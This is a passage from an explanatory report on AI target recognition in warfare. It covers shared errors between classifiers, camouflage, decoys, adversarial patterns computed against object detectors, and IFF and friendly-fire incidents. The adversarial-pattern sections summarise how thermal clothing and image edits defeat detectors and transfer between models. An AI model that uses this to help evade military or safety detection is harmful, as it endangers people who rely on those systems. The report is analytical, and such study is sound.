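Applying this finding to the two 90 percent classifiers puts them in the middle row of the table, where they disagree on 10 percent of the vehicles and each shares half of its errors with the other.

Jiang and colleagues trace the match to calibration, though of a whole population of retrained networks rather than of a single one. Suppose that 70 percent of the networks label each vehicle in some group "tank" and the other 30 percent label it "truck". The population is well calibrated if 70 percent of these vehicles really are tanks. The chance that two randomly chosen networks disagree about one of them is

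0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

A randomly chosen network mislabels 30 percent of the tanks and 70 percent of the trucks, so its error rate is also 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. The two rates match because the networks' labels are split between tanks and trucks in the same proportion as the true labels.

The disagreement rate no longer matches the error rate when many of the networks make the same mistake. Suppose that 95 percent of them label each vehicle in the group "tank", perhaps because all have learned the same shortcut, but only 70 percent of the vehicles are tanks. Two networks chosen at random then disagree 9.5 percent of the time, while their error rate is 32 percent.

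Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of changed conditions using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. For pre-trained networks, disagreement roughly matched the error rate in most combinations of training and test styles. It did not match when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

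An army's developers could run two retrained copies of a detector on unlabelled video from a new front and count the conflicts, but Jiang and colleagues point out that confirming the calibration takes labelled images, which the method was meant to avoid. The count still gives a lower bound on error. Whenever two copies give an object labels that cannot both be true, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate must be at least half the disagreement rate. A high count therefore proves that there is a problem, but a low count does not rule one out, because both copies may make the same mistakes.

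### Models that err together

Models with different designs can still make similar mistakes. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 networks, all trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. The most consistent pair on line drawings, with a κ of 0.79, came from two different design families and had 18 and 121 layers. The shared training images are a likely reason.

Model design seems to affect shared error more when models are small and trained on little data. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several types of image classifier on the same 2,000 photographs. The errors of two convolutional networks correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other types. The researchers deliberately left the models unoptimized, so the result is weak evidence about a finished detector.

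The largest recent comparison, *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), tested 17 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The models came from eight families, and those within a family share a design and training methods. On the main set of about 20,000 questions, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. Part of the correlation must arise because some questions are hard for any model.

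Correlation reduces how much each additional model contributes. If *n* models each have the same variance and every pair has the correlation *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n* times that of a single model. With independent models, the factor would be 1 ÷ *n*. The correlated group is therefore worth

effective number of voters = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five models with a correlation (*r*) of 0.67 count as 5 ÷ 3.68, or about 1.4 independent models. Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping, because this number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, or about 1.5 here.

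Bugaud estimates that all 17 models together amount to 2.5 to 3.6 effective voters, depending on the set of questions. That calculation in effect uses the squares of the correlations, whereas the simpler formula would give fewer than two. By either definition, the 17 models carry the information of only a few.

When the 17 models voted on answers, the most accurate model overall was right but outvoted on 1.5 to 6.5 percent of the questions. Five of the models belonged to one family, so a mistake they all shared got at least five votes. Voting helped on questions that required reading text in an image, scoring 85.9 percent against 82.9 for the best single model. On another set of questions, it did slightly worse than the best model. Voting with eight models, one from each family, worked about as well as voting with all 17 on two of the three sets.

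These figures are not estimates for military detectors, which report boxes and classes instead of answering questions. Still, detectors from two suppliers have much in common if both start from the same public network and add the same public drone images. In the German thermal benchmark, a small example closer to the subject, all seven YOLO detectors missed many of the same drones along one façade.

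Evidence from language models, which work with text rather than images, suggests that shared errors may become more common as systems improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with one third expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

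The random baseline makes the overlap look more surprising than it is, because some wrong answers are more likely than others. A tank, for example, looks more like an infantry fighting vehicle than like a bus. But two systems need not make the same mistake. In the radar experiment by Fu and colleagues, two networks mostly mistook the same T-72 for different vehicles.

The results of Kim and colleagues are more consistent with those of Lockfisch and colleagues than they might seem. More accurate models make fewer errors and so disagree less often, but the errors that remain may be ones they share. Some of the chest X-rays, for example, received the same wrong label from every network. If military detectors follow this pattern, they will disagree less often as they improve, and their remaining mistakes will be harder to find by comparing their outputs.

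### People and networks make different mistakes

A human observer may offer a more independent check than another network. On images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues found a κ of 0.71 between two networks, one of them modelled on the primate brain. It averaged 0.33 between two people and only 0.07 between people and a standard network. The conflict between shape and texture may exaggerate the difference.

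Newer networks have caught up with people in accuracy on distorted images, but they don't make the same errors. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, broke photographs into mosaics, cut them into lines or covered them with shapes and stickers, then asked 19 people and 58 vision models to identify the objects. The best model identified 67.5 percent of the objects correctly, the best person 55.2 percent and the average person 47 percent. When stickers hid between two thirds and nine tenths of the object, the leading model scored 53 percent and the best person 36 percent. The researchers suspect that the models used the visible background.

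The κ between people and models ranged from about 0 to 0.45, depending on the model. If the same range held for vehicles, which nobody has shown, an analyst and software that were each right 90 percent of the time would both misidentify the same vehicle in 1 to 5 percent of cases. For two equally accurate networks with a κ of 0.71, the figure would be about 7 percent. But the people in these experiments judged each image without seeing a network's answer, and an analyst who first reads "military truck 0.62" on the screen may judge the pickup less independently.

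## Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patterns

Differences in sensors and training make recognition systems disagree. An enemy can also deliberately make them disagree, or make them agree on a wrong answer. Camouflage hides the features a model uses to recognise a class of object, and a decoy shows those features where there is no real object. An adversarial pattern is an arrangement of colours, or of warm and cool areas, computed to make a particular model fail.

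A net that hides a truck from a camera but not from a thermal imager makes the two systems disagree, which at least gives an operator a reason to look again. If the net also masks the truck's heat and blocks radar, the camera, thermal imager and radar all miss the truck, and their outputs look the same as they would for an empty field.

### Camouflage

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, researchers at TNO, a Dutch institute, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles of 15 types. They then tested it on 303 photographs of seven of these types under foliage, netting or multispectral covers, which reduce contrast in several wavelength bands at once. Average precision (AP) fell from 86.6 percent on uncovered vehicles to 56.8 percent on camouflaged ones.

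The team also used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs, then trained the detector again. In one version, the software worked from text instructions alone. In another, the team first tuned it on a few dozen real examples of camouflage and used a larger share of edited images. The table gives AP at the stricter criterion, averaged over three training runs.

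| Test photographs | No camouflage in training | Edited from text alone | Edited after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered vehicles | 86.6 | 87.7 | 85.6 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 | 62.9 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 74.8 | 72.3 |
| Multispectral covers | 75.4 | 70.9 | 79.8 |

Most of the photographs are close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles remain clearly visible. The detector had more trouble telling similar types apart than finding them. Six of the seven types, including the American M1A2, the German Leopard 2 and the Russian T-90, have a similar hull, turret, gun barrel and tracks. The same net might hide a vehicle completely from a distant drone, because the vehicle would cover far fewer pixels in the image.

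The two retrained detectors score almost the same on uncovered vehicles, but one is 11 points better on foliage and the other 9 points better on multispectral covers. Detectors from two suppliers who prepare for camouflage in different ways could therefore disagree in a new way that a test on uncovered vehicles would not reveal. Training on photographs with black bars drawn across them raised AP on camouflaged vehicles to 62.6 percent, so nearly half of the best gain may come from training on partly hidden vehicles rather than from learning what camouflage looks like.

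The smaller loss under multispectral covers is too little evidence to rank them as the weakest camouflage. The test had only 69 photographs of them, across four vehicle types, and ordinary photographs don't record how a cover affects heat or radar echoes.

Camouflage that works in one band of the spectrum may fail in another. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, put three cameras on one drone and trained a separate detector for each. One camera recorded heat and another recorded 25 narrow bands of red and near-infrared light. The third recorded polarization, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which depends partly on the surface that reflected them.

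The polarization detector found 62 percent of the camouflaged vehicles, the spectral one 59 percent and the thermal one 52 percent. So at least 9 percent of the vehicles were found by the polarization detector but missed by the thermal one. In one scene, the thermal detector missed a metal tank, which the researchers attribute to the low emissivity of metal. In woodland, the spectral detector reported plastic tanks where there were none.

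A combined system found 70 percent of the vehicles, with an average precision of 82.7 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for the best single camera. It counted an object as a vehicle if at least two of its three detectors agreed, or if one alone scored it above 0.75. This rule removes many random false alarms, but it would accept a decoy that fooled two detectors.

Wang and colleagues gave their detectors labels for fakes. The five classes included a plastic tank and a plastic missile vehicle alongside metal ones. But the overall AP is an average over all five, so it doesn't measure how often a detector mistook plastic for metal.

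### Decoys

A decoy only has to reproduce what the enemy's sensors record. The simple inflatable tank in the invented scene fooled the visible-light system but not the other two. More elaborate decoys also imitate heat or radar echoes. The invented reports below show how such decoys change the comparison between the three systems.

| Inflatable tank (invented reports) | Visible-light system | Thermal system | Radar system |
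|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates shape and paint only | tank | nothing | unknown object |
| Also imitates heat | tank | tank | unknown object |
| Also imitates heat and radar echo | tank | tank | tank |

A majority vote gives the wrong answer from the second row on. In the third, no disagreement remains to warn anyone.

A second sensor can greatly reduce false reports caused by simple decoys. Suppose an area holds 100 tanks and 100 simple inflatables, and a visible-light system reports 90 of each as tanks, so half of its reports are wrong. A thermal system reports 80 percent of the tanks but only 5 percent of the inflatables. If the two systems' errors are independent within each group, both report "tank" for 72 tanks and about 5 inflatables, so 94 percent of the objects they both report as tanks are tanks.

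If the inflatables instead imitate heat so well that the thermal system reports 80 percent of them too, both systems will report the same 72 tanks and 72 inflatables. Only half of these shared detections are tanks, the same proportion as with the camera alone. Only the enemy's decoys differ between the two cases, since the thermal system's software and its test results on real tanks are unchanged.

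Airborne decoys are mainly a problem for radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes Russian foam and wooden drones whose radar echo resembles that of an armed Shahed drone. According to press reports Maurin cites, these decoys made up half of the swarms launched at Ukraine. Each costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand dollars or more.

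Maurin served at a command post in Pokrovsk and later founded a decoy company, and so has both experience and a commercial interest. Maurin is nonetheless careful about machine vision, and calls the effect of deception on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". The article suggests that a decoy may work only until the enemy has trained its software on confirmed examples, and that even a decoy the software rejects may take up some of the analysts' time.

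### Patterns computed against a model

Researchers compute an adversarial pattern by keeping a trained network's weights fixed and changing the pattern until the network gives the object a low score. Such a pattern may exploit a quirk of one network and have little effect on another. It transfers if it also works against networks that were not used to compute it.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images Based on 3D Modeling*, tested clothing that looks ordinary to the eye but displays a computed pattern in thermal images. They filmed volunteers turning on the spot at distances of 3, 5 and 7 metres. The detector YOLOv9 missed the wearer in 80 percent of images indoors and 77 percent outdoors. It missed people in ordinary clothing 7 to 8 percent of the time, and people whose clothing had the same elements in random positions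 23 to 27 percent of the time. Most of the effect therefore came from the computed arrangement, but unfamiliar marks alone hid some people. The researchers counted anyone with a score below 0.7 as missed, so a lower threshold would have reduced the misses.

The team then tried the patterns on nine other detectors. The table shows the percentage of times three of them missed the wearer, first in computer simulation and then with real clothing. One pattern was made using YOLOv9 alone and the other using three detectors together.

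| Unseen detector | One-model pattern, simulated | Three-model pattern, simulated | One-model pattern, real | Three-model pattern, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 26 | 70 | 19 | 57 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 40 | 70 | 31 | 60 |
| YOLOv8 | 58 | 80 | 50 | 68 |

In simulation, the one-model pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv9 itself 86 percent of the time, but from DINO only 26 percent of the time. If both models processed the same images, they disagreed on at least 60 percent of them. The three-model pattern replaces much of this disagreement with false agreement. DINO missed 70 percent of the wearers and YOLOv8 missed 80 percent, so if they processed the same images, both missed the wearer in at least half of them. In those images, an operator who used one model to check the other would find that neither had detected anyone.

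Zhu and colleagues tried nine defences. The best, which added adversarial images to the training data, lowered the attack's success rate in simulation against YOLOv9 only from 86 to 75 percent.

Camouflage designed against one detector also transfers strongly to others in visible light. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) altered vehicles in photographs to resemble their surroundings and to receive low scores from a chosen detector. The average precision (AP) of other detectors fell from 86 to 98 percent on the original photographs to between 11 and 40 percent on the altered ones.

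The attack sometimes lowered a detector's accuracy more when it was computed against a different detector. On aerial photographs from New Zealand, alterations computed against Faster R-CNN lowered its average precision from 98 to 23 percent, while those computed against ViTDet lowered it to 11 percent. Ordinary camouflage probably explains part of this transfer, since any detector will have more trouble with a car that looks like grass. Fang and colleagues asked people which alterations best matched the surroundings, but that does not test whether an analyst would overlook the vehicle.

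Keeping a model secret offers limited protection against adversarial attacks. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, attacked a small network that labelled 73 percent of simple photographs correctly. They lowered its accuracy to 8 percent when they had complete knowledge of the network, and to 18 percent when they lacked its training data and guessed its design wrongly. They changed the pixels directly, which an enemy in the field normally can't do.

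### RAND's doubts and later physical tests

The RAND researchers doubted that such results would carry over to the battlefield. They attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They knew everything about the three detectors they were attacking, and their patterns had reduced detection to nearly zero in a digital version of the test. On the real Jeep, the patterns disrupted the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera could no longer resolve them. Zhang and colleagues estimated that hiding something from much greater distances might take patterns the size of football fields.

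They also argued that a pattern that works in 99 percent of video frames still fails often enough for tracking software to follow a vehicle. At 30 frames per second, the detector gets one sighting every 3.3 seconds on average. At the 77 percent success rate of the thermal clothing outdoors, it would get about seven per second. But this calculation treats each frame as a separate chance, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A pattern may work for a long stretch and then fail for several frames in a row, so the gaps between sightings could be much longer than the average.

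The team also simulated strong radar reflections on vehicles, which lowered a detector's average precision from 57 to 32 percent, but retraining restored it to 56 percent. The team expected that using several types of sensor would defeat most attacks, because a printed pattern does not change a radar echo.

The later work reduces some of these doubts. The thermal clothing worked when real people wore it, from every viewing direction, and against detectors its designers had not used to compute the pattern. Zhu and colleagues also list several newer attacks that work on visible and thermal detectors at once, which weakens the argument that a second sensor will expose the pattern.

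Distance remains a problem, because the thermal clothing worked well from 3 to 8 metres but quickly lost its effect beyond that. These distances aren't directly comparable with RAND's 30 metres, since the lens and the number of pixels matter more than distance, but both are short for military reconnaissance. A strike drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers the last 30 metres in about a second. A pattern that works only at that range might disrupt the drone's final approach but would not prevent earlier detection.

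The visible-light study leaves the question open. Two older methods that place a patch on the vehicle left AP at 88 percent or more on the aerial photographs, which fits RAND's scepticism about patches. Altering the whole surface was far more effective, but the physical test used images projected onto small 3D-printed models. The projections lowered the detectors' confidence, but the study did not include a drone flight over a real repainted truck.

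RAND concluded that these attacks pose less risk than academic research implies, partly because nets and other simple methods of hiding are cheaper and more practical. That conclusion is still reasonable for small patches seen from afar, but it does not cover decoys, which the study left for future work.

### The record from Ukraine in 2026

Photographs of Russian trucks with bold black-and-white markings began circulating in late May and early June. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identifies Ural and KAMAZ trucks in the pictures, with at least two patterns, one of them zebra-like.

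Observers are inferring the reason for the zebra stripes on Russian military vehicles. Pro-Russian bloggers cited in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* claim that the stripes deceive drones' automatic tracking systems, and one names the American-made Hornet, which uses AI in the last phase of its flight. A Russian military channel quoted in Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) thinks the stripes are unlikely to affect the algorithms in current strike drones.

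Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas gives a plausible explanation in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from the university's radionavigation laboratory (RNL). Striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training images, so a model may fail to recognise them. Humphreys also told the broadcaster RFE/RL that people easily see through the disguise and that any one paint scheme would stop working before long. Developers would retrain on thousands of images of painted vehicles, the Russians would change the paint, and the cycle would start again. Image editing might help developers respond faster, since the TNO team gained 13 points of AP on camouflaged vehicles without training its detector on any real photographs of camouflage.

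A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation programme, told RFE/RL that both sides keep adapting, but gave no specifics. No public test seems to compare how often drones detect striped and plain trucks. Tests of random patterns on thermal clothing suggest that unfamiliar markings can have some effect even when they haven't been optimised against a model, but those tests involved people at close range. The paint should also affect a thermal image much less than a visible-light one, so a drone with both kinds of camera might get conflicting results for the same truck.

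In November, a Telegram channel published photographs and video of mannequins in military gear at roadside positions in occupied territory. The mannequins imitate the small teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones. Analysts quoted in Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) say they are "likely" a response to drones that find and attack targets by themselves. The footage does not establish whether any drone has attacked one.

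The evidence for inflatables comes mainly from trade records. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that Russia has imported decoy aircraft, tanks, air-defence systems and artillery for about €110 million, mostly from China, under a customs code indicating that they are made of plastic sheeting. According to the article, the decoys can also imitate heat and radio emissions and fool radar. If so, some of them belong in the third row of the decoy table, but this description is no substitute for a measured detection rate.

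*russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*, published by Defense Express in December, gives the clearest account of how the decoys work in practice, though it concerns human observers. It relays footage and statements from Ukraine's 42nd Brigade. Russian troops placed a dummy launcher in plain view near real firing positions. In another case, they disguised a damaged tank as the one that had just fired and hid the working tank in a better shelter nearby. The decoys were meant to make observers stop searching. Software that reports only its highest-scoring object in an area would have the same weakness, because it would leave out the real weapon if the decoy scored higher.

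### When civilians resemble the disguise

There appears to be no public count of civilians harmed because a person or program mistook them for a disguised unit or misread a decoy. The cases below describe how such harm could arise, and are inferred from the way detectors learn.

Suppose an army moves soldiers in ten white vans on a road that 990 identical civilian vans also use. If the enemy trains its detector to report these vans as military, it can find the ten only by reporting all 1,000, so 99 percent of the alarms will be false. The law of war prohibits some uses of civilian disguise as perfidy, but civilians bear much of the danger when a force breaks the rule.

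Countermeasures can also shift risk onto civilians. If every striped truck in the new training images is military, the model may learn to identify military trucks by their stripes, and might then mislabel a road-maintenance lorry with hazard stripes as military. Lowering the threshold to recover camouflaged vehicles would also flag more civilian ones.

Real people may resemble decoys too. Developers who want a drone to stop attacking mannequins could train its software to ignore motionless figures beside a road. The software might then ignore a farmer resting in the shade or a wounded person who can't move. That would protect them from being targeted, but an operator who relied on the same software to check for bystanders might not know they were there when attacking a truck a few metres away.

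A successful decoy draws fire to its location. If it stands beside an occupied house, the explosion endangers the residents as much as an attack on a real launcher would, but destroys only a dummy.

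## Telling friendly forces from enemy forces

A recognition system that is never fooled by camouflage nets or decoys can still identify a T-72 tank correctly without determining which side it belongs to. This is an everyday problem in Ukraine, where both armies use Soviet-designed T-72s, T-80s and BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles, and both have put captured vehicles into service.

In terms of odds, a correct type label contributes this much:

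odds of an enemy after the label = odds before × (share of enemy vehicles of that type ÷ share of friendly vehicles of that type)

Suppose 60 percent of the vehicles in an area belong to the enemy, and T-72s make up a fifth of each side's vehicles. Because those shares are equal, a T-72 has a 60 percent chance of being an enemy vehicle, even if the detector scores the class at 0.99. A more detailed class list helps only where the two sides' equipment differs. If T-90s make up 5 percent of the enemy's vehicles and 0.1 percent of friendly ones (a few captured tanks), the label "T-90" raises the chance to almost 99 percent.

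### The IFF question and reply

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded radio exchange used mainly by aircraft, ships and air defences. A radar site sends a coded signal towards an object. If the object is a friendly aircraft, its transponder, a radio that answers automatically, checks the code and sends a coded reply. The site calculates the aircraft's distance from the delay. A reply that arrives after a thousandth of a second, not counting the transponder's processing time, comes from 150 kilometres away. Software then labels the radar track at that distance and direction "friend".

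An identification label can end up on the wrong aircraft's track. A one-degree error in direction amounts to 1.7 kilometres at a range of 100 kilometres, so two aircraft closer together than that may receive each other's labels. If their paths cross, tracking software can also swap their tracks, which leaves each aircraft with the other's label.

A valid reply is strong evidence of a friend, because an enemy would need the secret code to send one. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft may also fail to reply if its code is outdated or its own wing blocks the antenna. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* notes that a transponder that is broken or switched off by mistake could be enough to cause a shootdown.

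When enemies are rare, most objects that fail to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query may be friendly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over 30 days in which Patriot air-defence batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary. Suppose that one sortie in 1,000 failed to give a valid reply when a battery queried it. Then 41 friendly aircraft and nine enemy missiles would have given no valid reply, so 82 percent of the objects that failed the check would be friendly. The real failure rate is not public, but the board found that the encrypted IFF mode then in use "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises.

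### Position reports and the friendly carrier

Friendly units can also broadcast their own positions. The US Army's system for this is Blue Force Tracking. The Army was speeding up its development after the 2003 war, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Ships and aircraft share their positions over Link 16, a military radio network.

In the invented scene, all three image systems label the friendly armoured carrier a tank or an armoured vehicle, with scores of about 0.7 or higher. Suppose the carrier has no IFF transponder, as is usual for ground vehicles, mud covers its markings, and it is driving along a road the enemy also uses. A weapon set to attack armoured vehicles at a threshold of 0.60 would accept all three labels. Their agreement would even make the attack look better justified, and a fourth image system would not help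 identify the carrier as friendly. Only a position report matched to the right vehicle could prevent the attack.

A late report may be matched to the wrong one. Suppose the carrier sends its position while driving at 8 metres per second, and the report reaches the weapon 25 seconds later. By then the carrier is 200 metres further on, and the enemy truck under its net is 30 metres from the reported point. Software that gives each report to the nearest vehicle will label the enemy truck friendly and leave the carrier without an identity. The carrier could be anywhere within

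possible distance = position error + speed × age of the report

or 210 metres, if the position error is 10 metres and its speed has not increased. Holding fire on everything within that distance would protect the carrier, though it would also protect the truck. The software could instead move the reported point forward along the road, which works unless the carrier has stopped or turned off. It could also compare types, since the thermal and radar systems label the other vehicle a truck. That check fails when the two vehicles are both T-72s.

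A missing position report does not prove that a vehicle is an enemy, and neither does a missing IFF reply. Crews may keep radio silence, and jamming can block both the satellite signals a vehicle uses to find its position and the radio link it uses to report that position.

People make matching errors too. GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, examined a case from 17 February 1991 that resembles the invented one. American ground troops near the Saudi-Iraqi border had reported enemy vehicles to their north, and three Apache helicopters went to look. The commander leading them read the wrong grid coordinate from the navigation system. The crews fired on two vehicles that seemed to fit the reports. The vehicles were an American Bradley and an M113 armoured carrier, and two soldiers died. The ground troops' report may have been accurate, but the commander matched it to the wrong vehicles.

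### Markings and behaviour

Painted symbols and coloured panels can identify friendly forces without a radio. In Ukraine, Russian vehicles have carried the letters Z and V, and Ukrainian vehicles have carried white crosses. But mud can cover these markings, an enemy can copy them, and from a distance they may be smaller than a pixel.

In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. According to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the pilots had sent identification friend or foe (IFF) queries but got no consistent reply. Each then made one visual pass, but probably could not read the markings at that speed, height and distance. The lead pilot identified the helicopters as Iraqi Hinds. The Black Hawks carried fuel tanks on stub wings where a Hind carries weapons, and both pilots said they had not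 recognised the difference. The wingman could not positively identify the helicopters but did not tell the lead pilot.

The crew of an American AWACS radar aircraft knew that Black Hawks had flown into the area. They also had access to electronic information about friendly aircraft near the F-15s' contacts. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts to the AWACS crew, who did not mention the helicopters. The pilots relied on shape to identify the helicopters, although the AWACS crew had the information to identify them correctly.

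Investigators never settled why IFF failed. The president of the Air Force's investigation board blamed an incorrect code in the helicopters, but GAO rejected that explanation. With some of the settings the pilots described, the F-15s should have received a reply whatever code the Black Hawks were using.

Behaviour is another clue. A tank that fires on friendly positions is probably hostile, and an aircraft on an agreed return route at the agreed height is probably friendly. Both inferences depend on reading the behaviour correctly. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. The airliner was climbing, but a naval specialist told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the people watching the display thought it was a descending F-14 fighter.

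### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In Iraq, Patriot batteries automatically classified objects by their behaviour. Their rule-based software compared radar track measurements with limits that engineers had set in advance. It used no neural network, so training data and random starting weights played no part in its errors.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the system analysed speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, and its criteria were very broad because they had to cover missiles from around the world. A jet coming in to land could meet them. The screen showed a missile heading straight for the battery. The crew tried identification friend or foe (IFF) and fired under its self-defence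 rules. Both airmen died three minutes after the classification.

The Tornado's crew had no reason to suspect a problem. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the IFF equipment had probably lost power while appearing to work normally. The battery was also operating autonomously, so it had no other unit to check its judgment.

American and British investigators stressed different causes. US Central Command (CENTCOM) attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In a statement to the British parliament, the defence minister Caplin (2004) also listed the wide classification criteria and rules of engagement that were not robust enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* adds firing doctrine, crew training and IFF procedures.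 The British account explains more, because a silent transponder could leave the Tornado unidentified, but the behaviour rule was what led the system to classify it as a missile.

On 2 April, two Patriot missiles hit an American F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board's summary mentions a second misclassification, apparently of this jet, as a ballistic missile. The full report is classified. Fox News describes another incident in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot took the battery for an enemy one and bombed its radar.

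The physicist Theodore Postol told the Los Angeles Times that, with Iraq's air force grounded, Patriot crews had no reason to fire at any aeroplane. His reasoning about base rates was sound, but a rule against shooting at aeroplanes would not have saved a jet that the software had already labelled a missile. The rule would have had to apply before the software classified the object, for instance by barring fire at anything in a return corridor.

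Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on whether it is measured per engagement or per sortie. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18 percent, which matches two aircraft in 11 engagements. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. The rate per sortie describes the danger to a pilot on a single flight, but the rate per engagement is more relevant to someone deciding whether to fire.

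The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, AWACS aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships lacked the links and software to match their tracks of the same aircraft. It recommended repairing IFF, sharing more information between systems, creating safe return corridors and giving operators more control over a largely automatic process.

### What happened at Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited two anonymous officials who said the defenders might have confused the attacking drone with an American one returning to the base. If so, they mistook an enemy drone for a friendly one, the reverse of the Patriot error.

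The final Army inquiry, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained with more than half of it withheld, gives a different account. At 5:30 a.m., the crew in the operations centre was watching an American drone finish its flight. A minute later, the radar display showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew and a powerful camera stayed on the friendly drone as it came in to land. The enemy drone struck at 5:35.

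Investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Crew members said they had not seen the drone on their screens. They remembered two objects, which they had judged to be birds or too far away to matter. The radars could not classify an object as a drone, and the Army had turned down the base's request for a better radar.

According to the published findings, the enemy drone was labeled "unknown", and no one resolved that label or mistook the drone for a friendly one. The returning American drone still mattered because it drew attention away from the enemy drone. The militia may have timed the attack to coincide with the American drone's landing.

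### Friendly fire since December 2024

The most detailed recent findings come from a US Navy inquiry, published in December 2025, into friendly fire by the cruiser USS Gettysburg. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea, the cruiser fired at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

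The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi anti-ship missile. Marine Corps Times (2025) reports that both jets were tagged "unknown" and that observers on the Gettysburg believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Elsewhere in the strike group, a legal officer noticed "blue tracks", which mark friendly forces, on a supposed missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

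Several faults kept the cruiser's crew from identifying the jets as friendly. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening and had worked badly for weeks. The IFF display sometimes showed old replies, and the replies did not always match the tracks the ships shared. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift, unaware that IFF had failed, took over while the jets were returning. The new operators treated the missing replies as evidence about the jets, when the cause was a fault on their own ship.

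U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group, but no equipment fault. Training surely mattered, since the Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. But a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, so the press summary is too narrow. The investigators still held the captain responsible, judging that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available.

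No comparable findings are public for the losses of 2026. On 2 March, local time, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a report, based on three unnamed sources, that a single Kuwaiti fighter fired all the missiles. Neither government has confirmed this, according to Air Data News.

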